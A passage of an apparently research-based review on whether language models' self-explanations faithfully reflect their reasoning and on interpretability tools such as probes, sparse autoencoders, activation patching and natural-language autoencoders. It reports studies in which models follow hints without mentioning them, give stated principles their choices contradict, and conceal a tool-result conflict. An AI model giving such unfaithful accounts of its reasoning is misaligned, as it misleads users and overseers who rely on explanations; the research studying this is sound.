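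In the other experiment, each model got several attempts. If models omit the hint only because space is limited, more attempts should raise the chance that at least one explanation mentions it. With the professor hint, that chance rose to nearly 90% after 16 attempts for Gemma-3-4b, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was a hidden answer key or a pattern of black squares marking the answers, more attempts hardly helped.

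The 90% figure offers users limited reassurance because they normally read only one explanation. If the attempts were independent, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations would mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time. The later version of the paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), makes the more modest claim that missing hint words alone do not prove an explanation unfaithful. This is right, and it matters to researchers who want to know whether a chain of thought contributes to the model's answer. It matters less to a job applicant who receives an explanation that accurately describes several minor factors but omits the one that decided the outcome.

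Hint tests also need models that follow the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that models do this less as they improve, and quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stated that the company had no workable test of faithful reasoning. That statement may have been too pessimistic about hint tests. Dhoot repeated an earlier experiment on 11 models from six families, including Claude Opus 4.8, and found that they still followed simple hints without acknowledging them. Hints that required computation had almost no such effect. This fits Anthropic's 2025 suggestion that a model may be unable to leave its real reasons out of its chain of thought when the task is hard enough to require one.

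### Influence-and-mention tests

An explanation that listed every word of the question would pass any hint test, because it would always include the hint. An influence-and-mention test avoids this by also counting insertions that don't change the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test with a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model answers "to be helpful". When the tester inserts the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model's answer changes to "to take credit". The insertion influenced the answer, so the explanation should mention it. If the answer had stayed the same, a faithful explanation would not have needed to mention it.

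The tester repeats this with many insertions and calculates the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. A correlation of 1 means that the explanations mentioned exactly the insertions that changed the answer, while 0 means that the mentions don't indicate which ones did.

Take a made-up case with 100 insertions:

| | Explanation cites the insertion | Explanation does not cite it | Total |
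|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer stayed the same | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The correlation is

(15 × 40 − 5 × 40) / √(20 × 80 × 55 × 45) ≈ 400 / 1,990 ≈ 0.20

A test limited to the changed answers would give this model a score of 75%, because the model named 15 of the 20 real causes. But it also cited 40 insertions that had no effect, so nearly three quarters of its 55 citations were wrong. The low correlation reflects these errors.

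The measure also counts an insertion as influential only if the answer changes, so a word that cuts the model's probability for its answer from 95% to 55% counts as having no influence. It misses paraphrased mentions too, because Cheah and colleagues look only for the inserted word or its grammatical variants.

### Does the explanation help someone predict the model?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* judges an explanation by how far it helps an observer predict what the model would do if the input were changed, a quality known as counterfactual simulatability. The score is

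normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the observer's error rate without the explanation, so the result is the share of errors that the explanation removes. If an observer predicts 80% of the model's answers correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. A negative value means the explanation makes predictions worse.

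The experiment tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave, as well as moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. There were 7,000 pairs of questions, each with an original and a changed version. The changed version came from a real record that differed from the original in at most two respects, such as the patient's age and cholesterol, except in the dilemmas, which the researchers prepared separately. Five other language models served as the observer.

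Explanations improved observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The conclusion held when observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. Explanations helped most for diabetes predictions, with an average gain of 42.8%, and least for moral choices, at 6.0%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the closed models.

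About 5% to 15% of explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers mispredicted the model's next answer after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Both choices killed the men, and the stated principle accounted for only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

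The wider data gave little evidence that models' explanations mask social bias with respectable principles, as they seem to in that example. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that models mostly have difficulty describing how they use the factors that matter to a task.

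This is the best evidence in favour of self-explanations, and it comes from recent models and realistic cases. But it is an average over choices between two options, mostly based on a short list of facts, so it doesn't establish that explanations of long, open-ended answers are equally informative. Nor does it establish that people would benefit from the explanations, since the observers were language models.

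### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

A developer can try to train a model to score better on tests of its explanations. One indirect approach is to make the model depend more on its written reasoning. In its 2025 study, Anthropic trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, hoping it would then mention hints more often. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

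Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained on explanations directly. There is no stock of true explanations to learn from, so they constructed approximate ones from the model's behaviour. They removed each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's probability for its own answer fell:

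influence of a word = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without that word)

The explanation in each training example was the word that had the largest influence on the model's answer. If the model had labelled "I hate waking up early" as negative, for example, the training example might give "hate" as the most important word. Two versions of Tulu-2, an older open model, were trained on these examples and then tested on how often removing the word they named changed their answer. When the larger version judged the sentiment of social media posts, this share rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. The model also got better at rewriting a sentence to flip its own answer, and its success rate rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. Most other combinations of task and explanation style improved, though a few got worse.

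Despite the low scores for naming a word, some of the explanations that failed may have been true, because removing one word is often not enough to change an answer. Even the constructed explanations passed this check only 30.4% of the time.

Some of the improvement carried over to tasks the models weren't trained on. After learning to name important words in social media posts, the larger model improved by 7.2 percentage points at explaining its judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points at explaining how it sorted news by topic. Models trained to black out the important word or to rewrite the sentence struggled to explain their answers on new tasks. But within the same task, training in one style of explanation often improved the others.

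In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the output that earns a reward. They rewarded the model for citing an insertion that had changed its answer and for leaving out one that had not. Each kind made up half of the training cases, so a model gained nothing by always citing the insertion or never citing it. For single inserted words, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and the model's mention of it rose from close to zero to 0.536 and 0.404. For inserted opinions, such as a note that the user's teacher favours option A, it reached 0.664 and 0.607.

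For comparison, they trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to detect this influence well, but they still left the insertion out when asked to explain their answers.

Again, the gains carried over better to new questions than to new kinds of influence. Correlations reached 0.691 on question sets not used in training. But when Llama was trained only on inserted words, its correlation for inserted opinions was just 0.178, and Qwen transferred even less. This is a serious limit, because a deployer can't train a model on every influence it might encounter.

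The high scores may be unreliable. The paper gives identical figures for inserted opinions under both kinds of training, so one set may be an error. The researchers identified the insertions that influenced the model's answers before training it and didn't update the list afterward, although training can change a model's answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers that shifted to match the old list. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which give a reader less context. Zaman and Srivastava warn more generally that a model can learn to mention hints without becoming better at identifying what decided its answer.

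### Do models have any access to their own processing?

A model could explain an answer fairly accurately without any access to how it produced that answer. It could infer from the question what would probably matter, as an outsider might. A model's knowledge of itself counts as privileged access only if it comes from something an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger, which people notice in themselves without watching their own behaviour.

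*In-Context Neurofeedback* also describes an apparent success that failed this standard. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. But Song and colleagues found that a model prompted to write a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

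Van Duijn and colleagues discuss two other results. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it drew on information its behaviour didn't reveal. Song and colleagues, by contrast, asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

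*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether models have privileged access, meaning special knowledge of themselves. It replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Without privileged access, the substitute should help observers just as much. The models' own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes.

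A model's own explanations therefore have some advantage, but substitutes from other capable models that knew only the question and the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Even the remaining advantage doesn't require a model to observe its own computation. A model that generally gives cholesterol a lot of weight may mention cholesterol when it explains one patient and rely on it again for the next. Work by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), points to this kind of general self-knowledge. They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice, and the models could report those weights accurately. The models may have stored this information during training instead of observing the weights in use.

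A more direct approach is to change a model's internal state and ask about the change. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the pattern of activations associated with a concept to Claude's activations while it was running, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials it did, and it could identify the concept. When the pattern was for text in capital letters, for example, the model described an "overly intense, high-volume concept". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports that models detected injected patterns at a moderate rate and never reported one when there was none. The models did best in their usual role as an assistant, so the ability seems to depend largely on the later training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

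An injected concept might push its own name into the output without the model detecting anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* discusses this worry, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. One reply is that the pattern for a concept such as "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected, so a report of an injection is better evidence of detection than a correct guess at the concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds support. It changed a model's internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and found effects on the model's reports that the text alone could not explain.

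Singh and colleagues accept that such reports depend on internal states, but doubt that the models are monitoring those states. A model might only register that something is odd. To test this, they added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported injections in these trials too, even after being told how to distinguish the two cases. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, which may do better.

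Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text matched or beat the models. When they removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, a model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

The evidence therefore suggests that models sometimes have some access to their internal states, but the access researchers have found is narrow. Noticing an injected concept also falls far short of identifying which of several facts about an applicant decided a recommendation. No experiment here shows that a model can reliably identify the deciding fact by observing its own computation.

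### Objections to tests that change the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. These tests change the input and treat a changed answer as evidence of what mattered, which is reasonable only if little else could have changed the answer.

One problem is randomness. Suppose an answer changes in 10% of runs after an edit, but also in 8% of runs without one. Most of the changes would then be unrelated to the edit, and an explanation that left it out would usually be correct. Testers can compare the two rates over many runs, and they can also estimate how predictable a model is at best. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* made this estimate for Qwen3-32B and found that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%. The explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounted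 for only part of the shortfall. Some studies instead make the model pick its most likely token each time, which reduces randomness but differs from how people normally use these systems.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with. Adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate. A tester can compare a meaningful edit with several trivial ones, such as changes in spacing, and count its effect only if it is larger than theirs. Cheah and colleagues obtained the answer separately, before asking for an explanation, so that the request would not affect the answer. But these controls don't remove the sensitivity. If a comma changed an answer, it was one of the answer's causes, and an explanation that lists only sensible reasons makes the answer seem firmer than it was.

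Edits can also make a text unnatural. Models sometimes refuse to answer when a text has words missing, or still label its sentiment after a tester has removed every word that expresses any. Artificial examples may contain patterns that let a model do well on the test for the wrong reason. Using real records, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* mostly did, avoids much of this trouble. Real records are easy to use when the input is a list of a patient's characteristics, but much harder when it is an essay or a long conversation.

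Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that many tests treat the parts of an input as if they worked independently. An application might have two weaknesses, each enough to cause a rejection. Removing only one wouldn't change the outcome, so a tester might wrongly conclude that it played no role. Changing two facts at once catches some of these cases, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

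Most of these objections justify better controls and more modest conclusions, but they don't account for Anthropic's results or the moral dilemma in which GPT-5.2 did not follow its stated principle.

### What a user can infer from a self-explanation

A user can treat the reasons a model gives as a better-than-chance guide to how it will handle similar cases. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an application is a lack of management experience, it makes sense to investigate that factor. But the explanation doesn't establish that the factor was decisive, and the user can't tell whether the explanation is one of the minority that are highly misleading. Long, detailed explanations are no safer to rely on, because Anthropic found that unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average.

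Omissions from an explanation are much weaker evidence. In Young's data, about two-thirds of the answers that had followed a misleading hint didn't mention it. So if an explanation doesn't mention an applicant's age, a recruiter can't conclude that age played no part. Asking "Did age affect your decision?" produces another self-explanation with the same weakness. An unexpected admission deserves follow-up, although models can also cite things that made no difference.

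The user can often test the stated reason by adding management experience to the application and resubmitting it several times. If the recommendation rarely changes, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. The same method works for a reason the model didn't give, such as age, though it is easier for a deployer to automate than for an individual to do by hand.

A user who only wants to know whether the answer is right can still assess the explanation as an argument, as Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend. A doctor, for example, can check whether the symptoms a model cites support its diagnosis. But someone who suspects discrimination needs evidence from repeated comparisons or from inside the model.

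## What can be read from a model's internal activity without asking it?

A model's internal activity consists of lists of numbers. In Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers, none of which has an agreed meaning on its own. Some methods of interpreting these lists show only that a piece of information is present. Others show that changing the information changes the model's answer, which is stronger evidence of how the model produced it.

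### Directions and probes

Many properties of a text correspond roughly to a direction among a model's activations, and the stronger the property, the further the activation lies along that direction. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) used such directions to score Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on six traits and showed the scores beside a chat window. One trait was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of telling the truth.

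For each trait they prepared five pairs of instructions, one telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it to show the opposite. They put 40 questions to the model under each instruction, which gave 400 responses. After discarding responses that didn't show what the instruction asked for, they averaged the activations on each side and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, v, is the trait's direction. The score of a new activation a is

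score = a·v / ||v||²

where a·v multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results, and ||v||² does the same with v and itself. If v = (3, 4) and a = (6, 3), the score is

(6 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) = 30 / 25 = 1.2

The activation is therefore the sum of 1.2v, or (3.6, 4.8), and a remainder of (2.4, −1.8) at right angles to v. The remainder does not affect the score.

Because v is the difference between two averages, the average for the trait always scores exactly 1 more than the average for its opposite, but zero has no fixed meaning. A score of 1.2 therefore has to be compared with those two averages, and is neither a probability nor 120% of the trait. It is nearer the sycophantic average if the honest and sycophantic averages score 0.5 and 1.5, but close to the honest average if they score 1.1 and 2.1.

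To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had another model write instructions asking for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. A straight-line fit between levels and scores explained at least 90% of the variation for all six traits. The fit is good, but they chose the layer that fitted best, and they compared the scores with the requested levels rather than with how the model then behaved.

A direction like this is one kind of probe. Another is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations from texts with and without some property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They report that probing between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, but caution that researchers still need to be careful about what the presence of that information proves.

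A model may fail to use information that can be read from its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier, trained on cases in which a model had given a wrong answer. From the last layer's activations, the probe identified the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Similarly, a probe that finds an applicant's age in a recruitment model's activations doesn't establish that age affected the recommendation. The model has processed an application that includes the age, so it would be surprising if no layer encoded it.

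### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of properties in advance. It is a separate network that splits an activation into a few components from a large learned set. One half of the network converts the activation x into a strength for every component, f₁ to fₘ, most of them zero. The other half multiplies each component's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation as x̂. Training minimises the average of

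||x − x̂||² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₘ|)

as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) sets out. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, the second penalises heavy use of components, and λ sets the balance between them. The set is large because models appear to pack more concepts into an activation than it has numbers, by letting the concepts overlap. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 components for its 3,584 numbers, and usually fewer than 1% of such components are active at once.

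The formula doesn't refer to meaning, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training would succeed just as well with components that nobody could interpret. After training, another language model, or sometimes a person, looks at texts in which a component is active and writes a label, which is a short description of what the texts share. A model then uses the label to predict where the component will be active in other texts, and the label is scored on how well the predictions match.

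Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined labels of this kind for Llama 3.1. Some were accurate, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms" for a component that was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Another component, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin" because it responded to the letters "coff". A third, whose label described exposure to hazards and influential experiences, was also active on text about a photographer adjusting a camera's exposure. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so they show that labels can mislead but not how often they do.

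*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how many of a model's internal components are well explained. Three specialists each spent about two hours judging components from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and software extended their judgments to all 16,384 components. In the three sessions, only 45% to 51% counted as well explained. Most of the others were active on texts with no evident pattern in common, so a better label would not have helped.

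These percentages are rough. Each specialist assigned final categories to only 85 to 106 components by hand. Software then extended those categories to other components, but its results agreed poorly with a slower review of a sample, though that sample contained many hard cases. Automatic scoring without human judgment was worse at catching meaningless components. Of the components that the review had classed as noise, it rated 58% as well explained.

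A label can also be accurate without identifying a single component. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 components of two small models that experts had labelled by hand. Of these, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other component, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Some repetition is expected, since the collection is mostly about grammar and covers many layers. But a report that a model used its "plural nouns" component could refer to any of those 101. McCann also cites evidence that casts doubt on the components themselves. Training a second autoencoder on the same model yields a different set of components, and autoencoders for models with random, untrained weights get label scores similar to those for trained models.

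Even if every component of a model's activations were labeled perfectly, there would be too many labels to read. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of component activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. One way to reduce the reading is to use natural-language autoencoders, which turn an activation into sentences. Another is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before splitting them into components.

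Anthropic describes an assistant that was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95. The strongest ordinary components concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest component of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A Claude model preferred the averaged version's description of a turn 77% of the time. But the averaged version's descriptions were less reliable for identifying which of ten turns they belonged to, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary components. These results are preliminary and rest on a language model's judgment.

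### Interventions

Probes and labels show what tends to occur together. To find out what an activation does, a researcher has to change it. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and observes whether the answer changes. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate this with two prompts and three runs:

1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
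2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. The model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the first run.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied activation carried enough information to change the answer in that context. If it still produces "Rome", the information that determined the answer was somewhere else. A single patch rarely shows much, so researchers usually repeat the test across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

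In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the activation that changed the answer came from the word "Tower" at layer 20. They also converted this activation into scores for words, as though it came from the last layer. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Someone who relied on these scores might have expected the patched model to answer "France", but it answered "Paris".

Interventions can also distinguish what a probe reads from what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B when the model had been told to judge factual statements wrongly. They ranked sparse-autoencoder components once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings.

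Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of components from the activations and let the model finish. In the main experiment, removing components that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of the statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When they ranked components on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The components that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had some effect on answers, but less than their probe ranking would suggest.

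Interventions can expose a bad label too. Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "references to coffee" component and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but with the component suppressed it used words such as "casket".

Correctly predicting the result of an intervention before it is known is stronger evidence for an account of a model than finding a label that summarises examples already seen. Many different labels may fit the same examples, but a wrong account of the model will often predict the wrong result.

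The best-known example involves an attribution graph, a diagram of which components influenced which others on the way to an answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, as Šekrst and Geld recount. In the graph, a component for "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested that the model had worked out the state first. To test this hypothesis, the researchers suppressed the Texas component and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the component had stood only for Dallas, or for American states in general, the swap might have spoiled the answer, but it would be unlikely to have produced California's capital.

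Researchers can't easily draw such a graph from the model itself, because each of its units takes part in many unrelated concepts. Instead, they train substitutes, called transcoders, for the small networks in the model's layers. A transcoder imitates a network's output but computes it through sparse components that people can try to label. For each prompt, researchers then hold attention fixed at its original values, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes. This lets them calculate each component's influence on later ones by multiplication and addition, but the graph then doesn't explain why attention selected the words it did.

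The substitute makes errors, so researchers add a correction that makes its output match the original model's. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the corrected substitute behaves identically to the model, but only on that one input. This match doesn't prove that the substitute works the way the model does, because the correction would force a match even for a poor imitation. When the corrections contribute a lot to a graph, much of the model's answer remains unexplained.

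The Dallas experiment partly overcomes this problem. The components the researchers swapped belonged to the substitute, but the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept that this makes the test somewhat independent, and they treat it as the best available standard.

The result of an intervention also depends on its strength and location. To get the expected effect, Ronge and colleagues added twice the component's normal activity in one case and 15 times in another. Changes in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while changes in late layers often did little. An effect found by trying many settings and reporting the one that worked is much weaker evidence than an effect predicted with the setting fixed beforehand.

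### Models built to be readable

All these methods examine models that nobody designed to be read. A developer can instead train a model to pass its output through concepts that have names from the start. Guide Labs released one such model in February 2026, with eight billion parameters and downloadable weights (*Steerling-8B*, 2026).

Guide Labs had language models tag a large sample of text, then grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts. It trained Steerling-8B to recognise these, and the model also formed about 100,000 further concepts during training. Just before the output, the model splits its activation h into a part made of known concepts (k), a part made of discovered concepts (u) and a remainder (e). If w is the list of weights that belongs to a possible next token, that token's score is

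h·w = k·w + u·w + e·w

The first two terms split further into a contribution from each concept. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* emphasises that the split is exact.

The sum would be exact even if the concepts were random, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. A more useful guarantee is that the model uses the concepts to compute its output. Removing one at this last step changes a token's score by exactly the contribution the formula gives it, whereas the model may not use a sparse autoencoder's components this way.

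The design doesn't guarantee that the remainder is small or that a concept contains only what its name suggests. Guide Labs acknowledges both problems and illustrates the second with a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender, which would matter a great deal in recruitment.

According to Guide Labs' own figures, concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to the model's output on text held back from training, and removing the remainder has little effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, which had no names when training began. The company also reports a score of 96.2% for recognising the known concepts, which is the chance that the model ranks a text containing a concept above one without it.

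The split also explains only the last step. Ordinary transformer layers still compute h, and the concept contributions don't show how. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the leading concepts for part of the reply included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Small Number Representations", which is closer to a list of topics than to a reason for the reply.

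Steerling-8B also ranks the words of the prompt by their influence. It learned to write by filling in masked words, so a missing word doesn't make its input unnatural, as deleting words can for other models. The model can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble an answer, but Guide Labs says that resemblance doesn't show that a passage influenced the answer.

This design appears to reduce a model's ability only modestly at this size. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In the company's smaller experiments, the performance penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale. However, one of the models Steerling-8B beat in the February comparison was LLaMA2-7B, which dates from 2023. Nobody has yet shown how much this design would reduce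 the performance of a model as capable as today's best.

### What a deployer could run today

| Method | Access needed | Cost per question | Available to a deployer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait direction or other probe | The model's activations | One short calculation, after a few hundred examples to build the probe | Yes, for open-weight models |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations and an autoencoder for that model and layer | Little computation, but a lot of reading | Yes, for models with published autoencoders, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 |
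| Activation patching | The ability to read and overwrite activations | Three runs for one patch, often hundreds for a full search | Yes, for open-weight models |
| Attribution graph | The same, plus transcoders for that model | Substantial computation and expert work on each prompt | For some open-weight models, with the free software circuit-tracer |
| Model built to be readable | That particular model | Concept contributions come with the answer, while ranking the prompt's words takes repeated calculations | Yes, for Steerling-8B |

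How much work each method takes affects what it is good for. Karny and colleagues could calculate trait scores before the model began its reply, so a deployer could use a probe on every message or at every step of an agent's work. Checking labels is much slower. The specialists in Kim and colleagues' study took about 50 seconds to decide whether a component was well explained, and at that rate one person would need more than 200 hours for a single layer. Attribution graphs are better suited to investigating a few important answers than to routine monitoring.

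Steerling-8B is easy to obtain because Guide Labs distributes it as a software package, but the February release was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. A version with that training runs on the company's platform, which *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes as an invitation-only research preview.

A deployer that accesses a closed model through an API can't use any of these methods. Studying an open-weight model may suggest what to look for, but it can't show why the closed model rejected a particular applicant. The provider would have to run the analysis or give an outside examiner access to the model's internal activity.

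## Can internal activity be translated into plain language that a user can trust?

Probes produce scores and sparse autoencoders produce long lists of labels, and neither is much like an answer to a user's question. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), is more careful, warning that the descriptions often contain invented details and recommending that they be checked by other methods.

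### How a natural-language autoencoder works

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, that work on the activations of a third. Both start as copies of the model under study, which stays unchanged. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers save its activation at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
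2. The verbaliser receives this activation at a point in its prompt where a word would normally go, and generates a description.
3. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the original activation, and converts it back into an activation.
4. The researchers adjust the reconstructor so that its result comes closer to the original, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a close match.

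If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of

||h − ĥ||²

which means subtracting each number in one list from its partner in the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

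If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and the NLAs for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8. An FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true, because the formula only compares lists of numbers.

The formula doesn't require readable English either. The verbaliser could generate gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode, and in some early experiments the text did become garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a warm start and a penalty. In the warm start, another Claude model reads text snippets and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.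 This alone brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, the penalty grows as the verbaliser's wording drifts from the style it learned in the warm start.

To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. But the warm start has a drawback, because the verbaliser first learns what to write from another model's guesses.

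### Three cases and their checks

In the first case, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had settled on the rhyme before it began the second line. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the two outputs to a chosen strength, and added it to the model's activation at the line break.

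A strong enough edit stopped the model from using "rabbit" and made "mouse" and "house" its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt "mouse" version did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The rebuilt version may have been too rough, or the plan may have been spread over other layers and tokens.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the user's prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before it appeared and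 hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. This discovery supports the diagnosis well, although retraining the model without those examples would be a stricter test.

In the third case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Components for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

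The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph confirms where the answer came from but doesn't show whether the model was being deceptive.

### Does a good rebuild make a description true?

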